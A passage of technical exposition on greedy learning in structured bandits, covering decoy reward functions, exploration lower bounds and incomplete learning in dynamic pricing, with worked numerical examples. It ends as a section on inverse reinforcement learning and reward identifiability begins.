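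Linear rewards allow much stronger inferences, but they usually have decoys too. In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector a with mean reward θ·a, where the parameter vector θ is unknown. Suppose the arms are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and θ = (0.75, 0.25). The best arm is (1, 1), with a mean of 1, while (1, −1) has a mean of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under θ′ = (0.25, −0.25), the best arm is (1, −1), and its mean is also 0.5, since 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. So θ′ is a decoy, and a learner that settles on (1, −1) because of it gets 0.5 less reward per round, on average, than it would from (1, 1).

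Exact mean rewards for (1, 1) and (1, −1) would give θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5, so θ = (0.75, 0.25). A learner that keeps choosing (1, −1) learns only the second equation, which (0.25, −0.25) also satisfies.

The general proof also flips the sign of the arm's coordinate where θ is smallest. It works if the resulting arm still has a mean of at least dε, where d is the number of coordinates and ε the grid step for θ. This holds for most parameter vectors, but not for θ = (0.5, 0.5), where the arms (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a mean of 0. Every candidate θ has non-zero coordinates, so its best arm has a positive mean, and any arm with a mean of 0 or less must be suboptimal. This problem therefore has no decoy, and the greedy learner eventually finds the best arm.

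### One unknown number

Some classes of reward functions do let the learner work out every arm's mean from the mean of any one arm. *Global Bandits* (Atan, Tekin and van der Schaar, 2015) studies problems in which a single unknown number θ between 0 and 1 determines all the mean rewards. The learner knows the function μₖ(θ) that gives each arm's mean, and each of these functions is invertible. In one example, three arms have means 1 − √θ, 0.8θ and θ². If the second arm has a mean of 0.4, then θ = 0.5, and the other means are about 0.29 and 0.25.

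No two candidates in such a class agree on any arm, so there can't be a decoy. Atan and colleagues propose a greedy policy that estimates θ from each arm's average reward, averages these estimates, weighted by each arm's number of samples, and takes the arm that is best for the resulting θ. They prove that the policy takes suboptimal arms only finitely many times, so its regret eventually stops growing.

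Smoothness affects the speed of learning here. Suppose that θ = 0 and the learner observes an average of 0.0001 on the arm with mean θ². Because the square is so flat near zero, the learner infers θ = 0.01 and predicts a mean of 1 − √0.01 = 0.9 for the first arm. That arm's true mean is 1, so an error of 0.0001 in the observed average leads to an error of 0.1 in the prediction.

Atan and colleagues summarise this effect in an exponent they call informativeness, which is 1 when the reward functions are linear and smaller when some are very flat or very steep. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret of their greedy policy is at most of order T^(1 − informativeness/2), which is √T for linear functions. For the three arms above, the flat square and the steep square root each contribute a factor of 1/2, so the informativeness is 1/4 and the bound is T^(7/8). For any fixed θ, though, regret stays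 bounded as T grows. The bound is larger when θ is close to a value where the best arm changes. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, regret was 0.3 when θ was 0.17 away from such a value and 2.47 when it was 0.01 away.

Their main pricing experiment shows how much the assumed function class matters, even when the true function stays the same. There are 12 possible prices, and the mean revenue at price a is a(1 − aθ)², which expands to the cubic a − 2θa² + θ²a³. A learner that knows this formula can work out θ from any single price. The experiment compares this learner with a method that assumes only that revenue is a cubic that equals zero at a price of zero. This leaves three coefficients to fit, so the method needs samples from three prices. Atan and colleagues also tested cases where each price's true revenue differed from the formula by a random amount. With deviations of up to 0.01,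 the greedy policy, which uses the formula, had a regret of 1.58, against about 162 for the cubic method. With deviations of up to 0.05, the figures were about 10 and 291. In this test, the strong assumption was still useful when it was slightly wrong.

Invertibility is sufficient to rule out decoys but isn't necessary. For example, if the reward functions are parabolas with b = 1 and a known peak height of 0.8, only the position m is unknown. A mean of 0.79 at arm 0.5 leaves two possibilities, m = 0.4 and m = 0.6. The learner can't tell which is right, but arm 0.5 is suboptimal under both.

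### What smoothness buys a learner that explores

Smoothness matters more in contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information, the context, before each choice. For example, a doctor sees a patient's age and test results before choosing between two drugs. Each arm has a mean reward for every context, and the question is how far results from one patient carry over to another.

The usual measure of smoothness is Hölder smoothness, with a parameter β. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2019), in *Smooth Contextual Bandits*, define a function as β-Hölder if its Taylor polynomial at any point x approximates its value at any other point x′ with an error of at most L·‖x′ − x‖^β. The Taylor polynomial uses all derivatives of order below β. With β = 1, the polynomial is the constant f(x), and the condition is the Lipschitz condition. With β = 2, the polynomial is the tangent line, and the error is at most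 L times the square of the distance. A polynomial of degree k satisfies the condition for every β > k with L = 0, because its Taylor polynomial is exact.

For two arms and d-dimensional contexts, Hu and colleagues show that the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is of order

T^((β + d − αβ)/(2β + d)),

up to logarithmic factors, as long as the exponent isn't negative. Here α measures how rare near-ties are: the probability that the two arms' means differ, but by no more than t, is at most a constant times t^α. For α = 1, the exponent simplifies to d/(2β + d). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds then give the following regret.

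| Context dimensions | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |

These gains come from using data from more distant contexts. For β ≤ 1, a learner can achieve the best rate by cutting the space of contexts into small cubes and running a separate bandit algorithm in each. For smoother rewards, this wastes data. Hu and colleagues' algorithm instead fits a polynomial to the samples around each context, over a wider neighbourhood when β is larger. It chooses the better arm where the estimates clearly identify it and keeps exploring in the shrinking region where they don't.

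But the learner has to explore for any finite β. The proof that no algorithm can do better uses reward functions that take different constant values in different regions of the context space, with smooth transitions between them. The doctor can't infer the constant in one region from results in another, however many patients those results cover. Stronger assumptions do allow such inferences. Hu and colleagues mention a class of functions built from Gaussian kernels in which two functions that agree on an open region, however small, agree everywhere, which finite smoothness never guarantees.

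A greedy learner is not guaranteed the rates in the table. Slivkins and colleagues extend the tent construction to Lipschitz contextual bandits and find decoys for almost every problem. They place a tent over the action that some suboptimal policy chooses in each context, so a learner following that policy observes exactly the rewards it predicts.

The learner may also not know β. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, note that a learner explores more than it needs to if it underestimates the smoothness, and too little if it overestimates it. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every β without being told β. Their proof compares a smooth problem with rougher ones that differ from it only in one region of contexts. An algorithm that is efficient enough on the smooth problem rarely tries the inferior arm in that region,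 so it can't tell which problem it is facing without more of the exploration that the smoothness assumption was meant to reduce.

Statisticians can estimate a function from a fixed data set at the best rate without knowing its smoothness, so the difficulty comes from the learner choosing its own data. Gur and colleagues avoid this difficulty by also assuming self-similarity, which means approximately that a function's roughness is visible at every scale. The learner can then estimate β from coarse data and explore accordingly.

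### Infinite classes

The polynomial and Lipschitz decoys above use finite grids, as the decoy theorem requires. Slivkins and colleagues also prove a theorem for infinite reward classes, still with a finite number K of arms. It replaces exact agreement with agreement to within a tolerance ε.

For the positive result, they call a problem ε-self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm a remains suboptimal under every function f in the class with |f(a) − f\*(a)| ≤ ε. Knowing the arm's mean approximately is then enough to reject it. On such a problem, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/ε)² · O(log t), where T₀ is the length of the warm-up.

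The negative part requires a decoy in the ε-interior of the class, meaning that the class contains every reward function whose list of arm means is within Euclidean distance ε of the decoy's. With one warm-up sample per arm, such a decoy traps the greedy learner forever with probability at least e^(−O(K²/ε²)).

The learner in this proof fits a slightly different function after every reward. Suppose each other arm's warm-up average is below the decoy's value for that arm by between ε/(4√K) and 3ε/(4√K), and the decoy arm's average always stays within ε/(4√K) of its true mean. The list of all K averages is then within ε of the decoy, so it is itself a function in the class. This function is the best fit because it matches the data with zero error. The decoy arm always has the highest fitted value, so the learner keeps taking it.

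This argument needs the list of averages to stay in the class whatever the noise, so the class must contain a small ball in the K-dimensional space of all possible lists of means. Lipschitz classes contain such balls. If neighbouring arms' means differ by less than the maximum allowed, the list stays in the class when any of them changes slightly. The steepest tent has no such slack, but a shallower one does. On 11 arms, however, the parabolas form a three-dimensional set within an 11-dimensional space, and almost any change to a single mean produces a list that no parabola fits. Their ε-interior is therefore empty for every ε > 0, as it is for every polynomial class with fewer coefficients than arms and for linear rewards with more arms than parameters. Slivkins and colleagues write that the interior of a continuous class such as the linear functions typically includes nearly all of it,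 but for linear functions that holds only when the arms are linearly independent. When they are not, the negative part of the theorem doesn't apply to any function in the class.

Greedy learners can still get stuck in these classes. In the 11-arm problem, suppose b = 1 is known and h and m can be any real numbers. A learner that has taken arm 0.2 very often knows its mean accurately, so the fitted parabola has a value of almost exactly 0.64 at that arm. The position of the peak then depends on the single warm-up samples from the other ten arms. With noise of standard deviation 1, the fitted peak is normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. For about 6% of sets of warm-up samples, the peak falls between 0.15 and 0.25, which makes 0.2 the best arm under the fitted parabola. A learner that has settled on 0.2 then stays there, even though it is fitting a continuous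 class.

Economists and engineers found such failures in pricing long ago and call them incomplete learning. If demand falls linearly with price, revenue is quadratic in price, so this is close to the parabola problem. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), Rothschild connected pricing to bandits in 1974, and McLennan later showed that incomplete learning can occur even when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) gives a numerical example of an electricity utility that re-estimates its demand model each period and sets the price that looks best. The prices stop varying enough to correct the estimates, which can converge to the wrong values.

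In an extreme case, the demand curves of all the candidates cross at one price, which *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) describes as an uninformative price. Sales at that price carry no information about which candidate is true. A decoy requires only that one wrong candidate agree with the truth at that candidate's own best price.

### What rounding assumes

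Slivkins and colleagues warn that anyone who rounds an infinite class to a grid must do so consistently. Suppose the truth and a decoy both give the decoy arm a mean of 0.5. Rounding the truth to multiples of 0.1 and the decoy to multiples of 0.2 makes the two means differ, so the decoy disappears from the class even though the problem has not changed.

Rounding every function in the same way isn't always enough to preserve a decoy. In the 11-arm problem with b = 1, suppose the peak heights must be multiples of 0.1, as the positions are. The true parabola still has h = 0.8 and m = 0.6. A decoy would need a height of 0.64 at arm 0.2 or arm 1, and 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.55 or 0.44 at the other suboptimal arms. None of these is a multiple of 0.1, so the rounded problem has no decoy, and the theorem guarantees that the greedy learner succeeds. This is why the lemma for parabolas allows heights in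 steps of ε³, or 0.001 when ε = 0.1.

The guarantee for the coarse grid also has almost no practical value. A learner at 0.2 can rule that arm out as the peak only by establishing that its mean is 0.64 and not 0.6, the nearest height a peak could have. Estimating the mean to within 0.02, half that difference, takes about 2,500 samples even if 0.02 is only one standard error. The regret bound is far weaker still. The smallest difference between the true function and another candidate is 0.01, so (K/Γ)² is 1.21 million. With a hidden constant of 1, the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 20 million rounds. It also depends entirely on the true peak height being a multiple of 0.1, and a real shop would have no reason to assume that about its takings.

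## What lets a learner rule the rivals out, and what does it cost?

The learner fails to rule out a decoy because it keeps collecting data on which the decoy and the true reward function agree. This stops if circumstances vary enough from round to round, if each choice reveals more than its own reward, or if the learner deliberately chooses arms that look worse.

### Varied contexts

In a contextual bandit, the greedy learner follows the policy that is best under its fitted reward function. Slivkins and colleagues extend their two definitions from arms to policies. A suboptimal policy is self-identifiable if knowing the mean reward of the arm it picks in each context is enough to prove it suboptimal. A decoy is a candidate reward function whose best policy is actually suboptimal, and which assigns that policy its true mean reward in every context. Matching the true reward on average isn't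 enough, so each additional context adds a condition that a decoy must meet.

In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees a vector x(a) of d numbers for each arm a before choosing. The arm's mean reward is θ·x(a), where the unknown vector θ is the same for all arms and contexts. Let S_a be the finite set of possible vectors for arm a, and suppose that every combination of one vector per arm sometimes occurs. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if each S_a spans the d-dimensional space, the problem is self-identifiable.

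For any policy π, the proof finds d contexts in which the mean rewards of π determine θ. Suppose the vectors π has picked so far span only a smaller subspace V. (At the start, V contains only the zero vector.) Since S_a spans the whole space, every arm a can have some vector v_a outside V, and one of the possible contexts gives all the arms such vectors at once. Whichever arm π picks in that context, its vector adds a dimension to the span. After d such contexts, the picked vectors span the whole space. Their mean rewards then give d independent linear equations for the d coordinates of θ, which have exactly one solution. Knowing θ is enough to tell whether π is the best policy.

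A greedy learner on such a problem can't stay on a bad policy, because it learns everything even while following one. The variation can be very small. Slivkins and colleagues give the example of a fixed vector for each arm, with a small ε added to one coordinate at a time. This fails only if the fixed vector's coordinates add up to exactly −ε. Less variation makes learning slower. In related work they cite, every vector has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to it, and the greedy learner's regret over T rounds is at most of order √T/σ.

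The assumption that every combination occurs is necessary. Suppose one of two arms, chosen at random each round, shows (1, 0) and the other shows (0, 1). Each arm's vectors span the plane, but a policy that always picks the arm showing (1, 0) gives no information about θ₂. If θ = (0.5, 1), the candidate (0.5, 0.25) is a decoy, because it makes this policy optimal and correctly predicts its mean reward of 0.5.

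Variation in the wrong direction doesn't help either. Suppose arm 2 always shows (0, 1), while arm 1 shows (c, 0), with c varying between −1 and 1. Let the truth be (0.5, 1) and the decoy (0.5, −1). Under both, arm 1 has a mean of 0.5c, which is always between −0.5 and 0.5. Arm 2 has a mean of 1 under the truth, so it is always best, but a mean of −1 under the decoy, which makes arm 1 always best. A learner that has settled on arm 1 therefore gets no evidence against the decoy, however much c varies, and loses at least 0.5 per round.

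Decoys also remain in Lipschitz contextual bandits, as the tent construction showed. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy learning seems to need both diverse contexts and a reward class with few enough parameters that the learner can generalize to distant cases.

Waiting for the right contexts also takes time. With X contexts and K arms, their regret bound for self-identifiable problems is

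T₀ + (XK/Γ)²/p₀ · O(log t),

where T₀ is the length of the warm-up, Γ is the function gap (now over all pairs of a context and an arm), and p₀ is the probability of the rarest context. The learner follows a suboptimal policy only while some pair that the policy uses has fewer than about XK log t/Γ² samples. The context in that pair appears with probability at least p₀, and the pair then gains a sample. There are only XK pairs to fill, so the expected number of bad rounds is limited, but it can be a thousand times larger if the deciding context is one customer in a thousand.

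### More feedback from each choice

Slivkins and colleagues also prove a theorem for learners that receive arbitrary observations alongside the reward. Each candidate model specifies the joint distribution of the reward and the observation under every policy. The greedy learner picks the model that makes its data most likely and follows that model's best policy. A decoy must now match the true joint distribution under its own best policy, so an extra observation can eliminate a decoy but can't create one.

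In the shop that charges $4, for instance, 90% of customers buy under both the true function A and its rival B. If the shop also asked customers whether they would have paid $6, and they answered honestly, 70% would say yes under A and 50% under B. B would then no longer be a decoy, even though the shop had not changed its price.

The theorem covers MDPs in which the learner plays repeated episodes. Each policy governs a whole episode, and the learner observes the sequence of states and actions. A decoy must correctly predict everything that happens under its own best policy, including the transitions, but it can be wrong about states that this policy never reaches. For example, if the decoy's best policy is to price coats so high that some are always left in spring, a shop owner who follows it never sees what happens after selling out in January, so the decoy can be wrong about that.

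As before, greedy regret is at most logarithmic if there is no decoy, and linear for some warm-up data if there is one. The bound in the positive half is

T₀ + (|Π| · ln B/Γ)² · O(ln(|M| · t)),

with |Π| policies and |M| models. Here Γ is the smallest non-zero Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions for the same policy. (This divergence is the average evidence, in units of log-likelihood, that one observation gives for the true distribution over another.) B is a limit on how many times more likely any outcome can be under one model than under another, so the theorem excludes models that declare each other's outcomes impossible. The count of policies can make the bound very weak. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 fixed rules for choosing an action by state, and |Π|² is about a million.

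In the negative half, the warm-up contains many samples of every policy. If the decoy model had generated this data, the decoy would very probably fit it best. Because the likelihood ratios are bounded, the true model also generates data that the decoy fits best with positive probability. The learner then follows the decoy's best policy, for which the decoy's predictions are correct, so with positive probability no other model ever fits better.

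### The Graves–Lai coefficient

A learner that can't count on varied contexts or extra feedback has to explore, which means sometimes taking an arm that looks worse in order to test a rival. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) credits Graves and Lai (1997) with the classic lower bound on the cost. It applies to learners that do reasonably well whichever member of the class is true, in the sense that their regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of T. If f is true, the regret of such a learner is eventually at least C(f) · ln T, where the Graves–Lai coefficient C(f) is the smallest possible value of

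Σₐ η(a) · Δ(a)

over all numbers η(a) ≥ 0 that satisfy

Σₐ η(a) · KL(f(a), g(a)) ≥ 1 for every g in the class with a different best arm.

Here Δ(a) is the suboptimality gap of arm a under f, and η(a) · ln T is the number of times the learner takes that arm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions that f and g give the arm. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, it is (f(a) − g(a))²/2. The constraint requires the learner to collect expected evidence of at least ln T against every g, the amount needed to reduce the chance of accepting f when g is true to about 1/T.

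Sampling the best arm adds no regret, since its gap is zero. A learner can therefore rule out any rival that disagrees with f on that arm without incurring regret. The rivals that do require regret to rule out are those that agree with f on f's best arm but have a different best arm. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017) call these rivals confusing in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*.

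In the two-arm class {(2, 1), (0.5, 1)}, suppose that (0.5, 1) is true. Arm 2 is best, and both candidates give it a mean of 1, so only samples of arm 1 can distinguish them. Each sample of arm 1 provides (0.5 − 2)²/2 = 1.125 units of evidence, so η(1) must be at least 1/1.125 ≈ 0.89. Arm 1's gap is 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 × 0.89 ≈ 0.44. If the formula held exactly at a million rounds, where ln T is 13.8, the learner would need about 12 samples of arm 1 and incur a regret of about 6. If (2, 1) is true, arm 1 is the best arm, so the learner excludes the rival while earning the highest reward, and the coefficient is 0.

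The two cases rank in the opposite order for the greedy learner, which can get stuck when (2, 1) is true but always recovers when (0.5, 1) is true. Both rankings arise because (0.5, 1) is a decoy for (2, 1). When the decoy is true, a learner designed to be safe in both cases has to keep checking arm 1, because nothing it observes on arm 2 rules out (2, 1). The greedy learner skips these checks, which it needs only when (2, 1) is true.

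With one warm-up sample of each arm, the greedy learner's total expected regret under (0.5, 1) is only about 0.7, however long it runs. This is below the Graves–Lai bound, which applies only to learners that do well on the whole class. Under (2, 1), the same learner has a 31% chance of a permanent mistake, so its expected regret over a million rounds is about 310,000.

This connection holds for every finite class in which each function has a single best arm. If g agrees with f on f's best arm but has a different best arm, then g's best mean is higher than f's, so f is a decoy for g. Therefore C(f) is positive exactly when f is a decoy for some other candidate. As Slivkins and colleagues note, one cannot tell from C(f) whether f has a decoy of its own, which is what matters to a greedy learner.

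### Exploring just enough

The learner doesn't know f, so it can't calculate in advance how often to take each arm. OSSB, an algorithm by Combes and colleagues, solves the minimisation problem using the observed averages in place of the true means. If every arm already has slightly more samples than the solution requires, OSSB takes the arm with the highest average. Otherwise it takes the arm furthest below its required number of samples, or the least-sampled arm if that arm has too few samples for its average to be reliable. Making OSSB's two tuning parameters small enough brings its regret as close to the lower bound as one likes.

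How much exploration this takes depends on the class. If the arms are unrelated, every suboptimal arm needs a number of samples that grows with ln T. If the arms lie in a row and the learner knows that the means rise to a single peak and then fall, Combes and colleagues report that only the best arm's two neighbours need that many. They also cite a result that two popular approaches can't achieve the minimum even for linear rewards: optimism, which takes the arm with the highest plausible mean, and Thompson sampling, which takes each arm with the probability that it is best given the data. Both tend to abandon clearly bad arms, but such an arm is sometimes the most informative one.

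*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) points out that some structured problems allow bounded regret, but that OSSB can't achieve it because it keeps forcing samples even when exploration is unnecessary.

The coefficient can be large for smooth functions. Take the 11 arms 0, 0.1, …, 1 and the true parabola 0.8 − (a − 0.6)², and suppose the learner knows the curvature but not the peak's height or position. A rival that agrees with the truth at 0.6 but has its peak shifted by δ differs from the truth at arm a by 2δ(a − 0.6). One sample of arm a gives 2δ²(a − 0.6)² units of evidence and adds (a − 0.6)² to the regret. The ratio of evidence to regret is 2δ² for every other arm, so the learner gains nothing by choosing among them. A neighbouring arm becomes the best only if δ exceeds 0.05, so the coefficient is 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200. If the arms were 0.01 apart, it would be 20,000. With a continuous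 range of arms, rivals can have peaks arbitrarily close to the true one, and no finite coefficient is enough.

### Incomplete learning in pricing

Sellers usually face such a continuous range. Suppose a shop would sell 7.5 − 0.5p units a day at price p, but believes it would sell 10 − p. It expects revenue of 10p − p², which is highest at a price of 5, so it charges 5 and expects to sell 5 units. It does sell 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 units, as forecast, and earns 25 a day. At a price of 7.5, it would sell 3.75 units and earn 28.13, but it never finds this out because it never charges that price.

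Every price at which the shop sells anything, not just 5, is the best price under some belief consistent with its sales at that price. If the shop charges p and sells D units, it can believe that demand is 2D at a price of zero and falls in a straight line by D/p per unit of price. Under that belief, p is optimal and predicted sales are D. For example, true sales at a price of 6 are 4.5, so the belief is that demand equals 9 minus 0.75 times the price.

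Control theorists call greedy learning certainty equivalence, because the decision-maker estimates the unknown quantities and then acts as if the estimates were certain. Anderson and Taylor (1976) found in simulations that repeated least-squares estimation converged to the truth, and conjectured that it always would. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) disproved this with a case in which the decisions can converge to the edge of the allowed range. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proved a similar result for pricing.

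*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that learning can also stall when the range of choices has no edge. In its example, the decision-maker chooses any real number x and observes θx plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5, and the right choice of x is θ − 1, or 1.5. If the estimate of θ ever reaches 1, the decision-maker chooses x = 0. The observation is then pure noise, and the estimate stays where it is. Near that point, x is small and the observations carry little information about θ, so the estimate hardly moves. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate converged to 1 and was still there after 30,000 periods.

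The least-squares estimate in this example equals θ plus Σxε/Σx², where ε is the noise. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to θ if Σx² grows without limit, and to 1 if it doesn't. They also let θ drift up and down between 2.5 and 4.5. Again, about 20% of the runs ended at 1, because the observations don't depend on θ when x = 0. Varied contexts help a learner by changing what its choices reveal, but drift in θ doesn't change that.

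A seller who never commits to a single model can get stuck too. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that each customer buys at price p with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best prices under these two lines are 0.78 and 1.33. The lines predict different sales at both prices, so neither is a decoy for the other. But this seller assigns a probability to each line and charges the price with the highest expected revenue. When the second line has probability 2/3, average demand is 1 − 0.5p and the seller charges 1. Both lines predict that half of all customers buy at that price, so the average line acts as a decoy, even though it isn't one of the candidates, and the seller's beliefs stop changing.

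Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. A seller who starts at 50:50 therefore can't learn that the second line is true, and always ends up at 2/3 if it is. If the first line is true, the seller ends up there half the time. This follows from a property of Bayesian updating, that the expected final belief equals the initial one. With q as the chance of getting stuck under the first line,

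0.5 = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × q × 2/3,

so q = 0.5. Once stuck, the seller loses 8% of the attainable revenue if the first line is true and 6% if the second is.

### Forced price variation

The obvious remedy is to vary the price on purpose. If the shop with the belief 10 − p charged 6 for a while, it would expect to sell 4 units a day but would sell 4.5. The shop has to keep varying the price long enough to outweigh the noise, but by smaller amounts over time so that the cost doesn't grow in proportion to T.

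Den Boer and Zwart's method, controlled variance pricing, charges the price that looks best unless it falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices, in which case the seller must choose a price outside the interval. This keeps prices spread out, which a least-squares fit needs to separate the slope of demand from its level. The interval narrows as data accumulate. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) reports a simulation of electricity pricing in which greedy prices quickly settled on a wrong value and regret grew linearly. When random perturbations were added to the same rule, the estimates converged to the true parameters.

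A rough calculation with the parabola of curvature 1 gives the cost of the best possible schedule. Suppose that the learner knows the mean at an arm close to the peak and takes n samples at distance d from it. This costs about R = nd² in regret. Shifting the peak by δ changes the mean at that distance by about 2δd, so with noise of standard deviation 1, the samples locate the peak with a variance of 1/(4R). Choosing the estimated peak from then on costs about 1/(4R) per round. Over T rounds the total is

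R + T/(4R),

which is smallest at R = √T/2, where it equals √T. For a million rounds that is 1,000, compared with 160,000 for a learner stuck at 0.2, where the decoy from the earlier example has its peak.

*Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* shows that every pricing policy has worst-case regret of at least order √T. The argument uses an uninformative price that is also the best price under one set of parameters. A policy that learns quickly must avoid this price, so it loses revenue whenever those parameters are the true ones.

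With only two candidate demand lines, the seller loses much less money while learning. Harrison and colleagues prove that the total loss stays below a constant, however long the seller keeps selling, if the seller either avoids all prices within some distance of the uninformative price of 1 or charges a fixed test price whenever its belief comes close to 2/3. Neither line is a decoy for the other, so a seller that avoids the price of 1 learns which line is true from ordinary sales. In simulations, staying at least 0.2 away from that price cost about as much as the ideal profit from seven customers, and staying only 0.05 away cost the ideal profit from about 40. A well-chosen test price reduced the loss to the ideal profit from about four customers over 2,000 sales attempts, but with a test price of 1 the loss was as high as the ideal profit from 144.

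Keskin and Zeevi propose an alternative to deliberate experiments, in which the decision-maker estimates θ from a limited window of data whose length adapts over time. They prove that this avoids incomplete learning in a fairly general class of problems. A plausible reason is that an estimate based on less data fluctuates more, which keeps the decisions varied.

### When greed is the better choice

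Exploration is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to use what it reveals. Rothschild and McLennan originally found incomplete learning in sellers who follow the *optimal* policy but discount future profits. These sellers may do better to risk a permanent mistake, because the gain from correcting it would come too late to cover the cost of the experiments.

A fixed deadline has a similar effect. Suppose a greedy learner has a 1% chance of settling on an arm that is worse by 0.1, which gives an expected loss of 0.001 per round. If a learner that explores reliably would lose 5 more than the greedy learner in the early rounds, the greedy learner has lower expected regret when there are fewer than 5,000 rounds in total. But it is also riskier, since one greedy learner in a hundred loses 0.1 in every round to the end.

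Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, develop this trade-off for unrelated arms that pay 1 or 0. Their learner scores each arm by

(S + α)/(N + β),

where N is the number of times it has taken the arm and S is the number of successes, and it always takes the arm with the highest score. With α = β = 0, this is the ordinary greedy learner. Otherwise, each arm starts with β imaginary trials and α imaginary successes. They require α to be at least β times the best arm's mean, so untested arms look good at first and one failure is less likely to eliminate them.

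In the textbook failure, the best arm's first reward is 0 and an arm with a mean of 0.5 gets a first reward of 1, so an ordinary greedy learner never returns to the best arm. With α = β = 1, the best arm scores 1/2 after its first reward and the other arm scores 1. The other arm's score then drifts down towards 1/2 and eventually reaches or falls below it, so the learner tries the best arm again. The learner can still get stuck, but only after more bad luck.

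Zhou and colleagues split the regret over T rounds into two parts. The first grows with T, because the learner may settle on a worse arm. The second comes from the samples the learner takes before giving up on the other arms, and it doesn't grow with T. Increasing α reduces the first part exponentially but increases the second, so the best α depends on the horizon T. The formulas hold in a limit where α is large and the differences between arms are small, but Zhou and colleagues report that they are also accurate at the moderate settings in their experiments. In those experiments, the tuned greedy learners, including versions that weren't given the horizon or the arms' means, matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading methods.

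## What do the choices of an agent that has finished learning reveal about its reward?

If a shop that has finished learning charges $6 every day, the observer learns only that $6 is the best price. The true mean rewards at $4, $6 and $8 are 3.60, 4.20 and 3.20, but $6 would also be the best price if they were 0, 4.20 and 0, or 4.19, 4.20 and 4.19. Watching for another thousand days would not help the observer distinguish these reward functions, because an optimal shop would charge $6 every day under any of them.

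With more arms, one observation rules out a larger share of the possible reward functions. If the observer starts with no reason to favour any of 100 prices, seeing the best one eliminates 99% of them. The remaining 1% still includes reward functions with suboptimality gaps of every size. This also assumes that the shop learned correctly. If a decoy had led it to settle on $4, the observer would wrongly conclude that $4 is the best price.

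### Ng and Russell's condition

In an MDP, an optimal action may bring little reward now but lead to better states later, so the observer has to consider all future rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, in an MDP with finitely many states and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state.

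We write R as a column of numbers, one per state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next states after taking a in s. Let P_π be the same matrix for the observed policy π. The long-run value of following π is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the expected discounted visits to each state.

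A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation helps, meaning that the agent can't gain by taking some other action a once and then returning to π. The agent receives R(s) in the current state whichever action it takes, so only the value of the next state matters. Optimality therefore requires P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

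Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow the same steps from Bellman's optimality equation. With n states and k actions, the condition consists of n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each action the agent doesn't take in each state.

For example, take two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always work. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent switches in A and stays in B. Then V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B). In both states, the other action would take the agent to A instead of B, so both inequalities become V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). An observer who has seen the agent's choice in every state has therefore learned only that B's reward is at least as high as A's.

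Other behaviour can reveal more about the reward. Switching in both states is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two values must be equal. This requires R(A) = R(B), which means the agent is indifferent between the states.

The rewards that satisfy the condition make up the feasible set. Each inequality is linear in R, so every weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible, which makes the set convex. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number also keeps it feasible, so the set is a cone with its tip at zero.

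The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward is always in the set, because every policy is optimal under it. The same is true of every constant reward. If the observer knows that the agent's policy is the only optimal one, the inequalities become strict and exclude these cases. But they still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because multiplying a feasible reward by a small positive number preserves strict inequalities.

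Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing one member of the set. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the rule as a linear programme that picks the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. The rule is a convention, and nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that its true reward satisfies it.

More data don't remove the need for such a convention. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) analyse a related method and show that, with n states and k actions, it needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. Ignoring constants, with 4 actions that is about 370 samples for 10 states and about 60,000 for 100 states. With that many samples, the observer can find a reward in the feasible set, but it need not be the true reward.

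### Potential shaping

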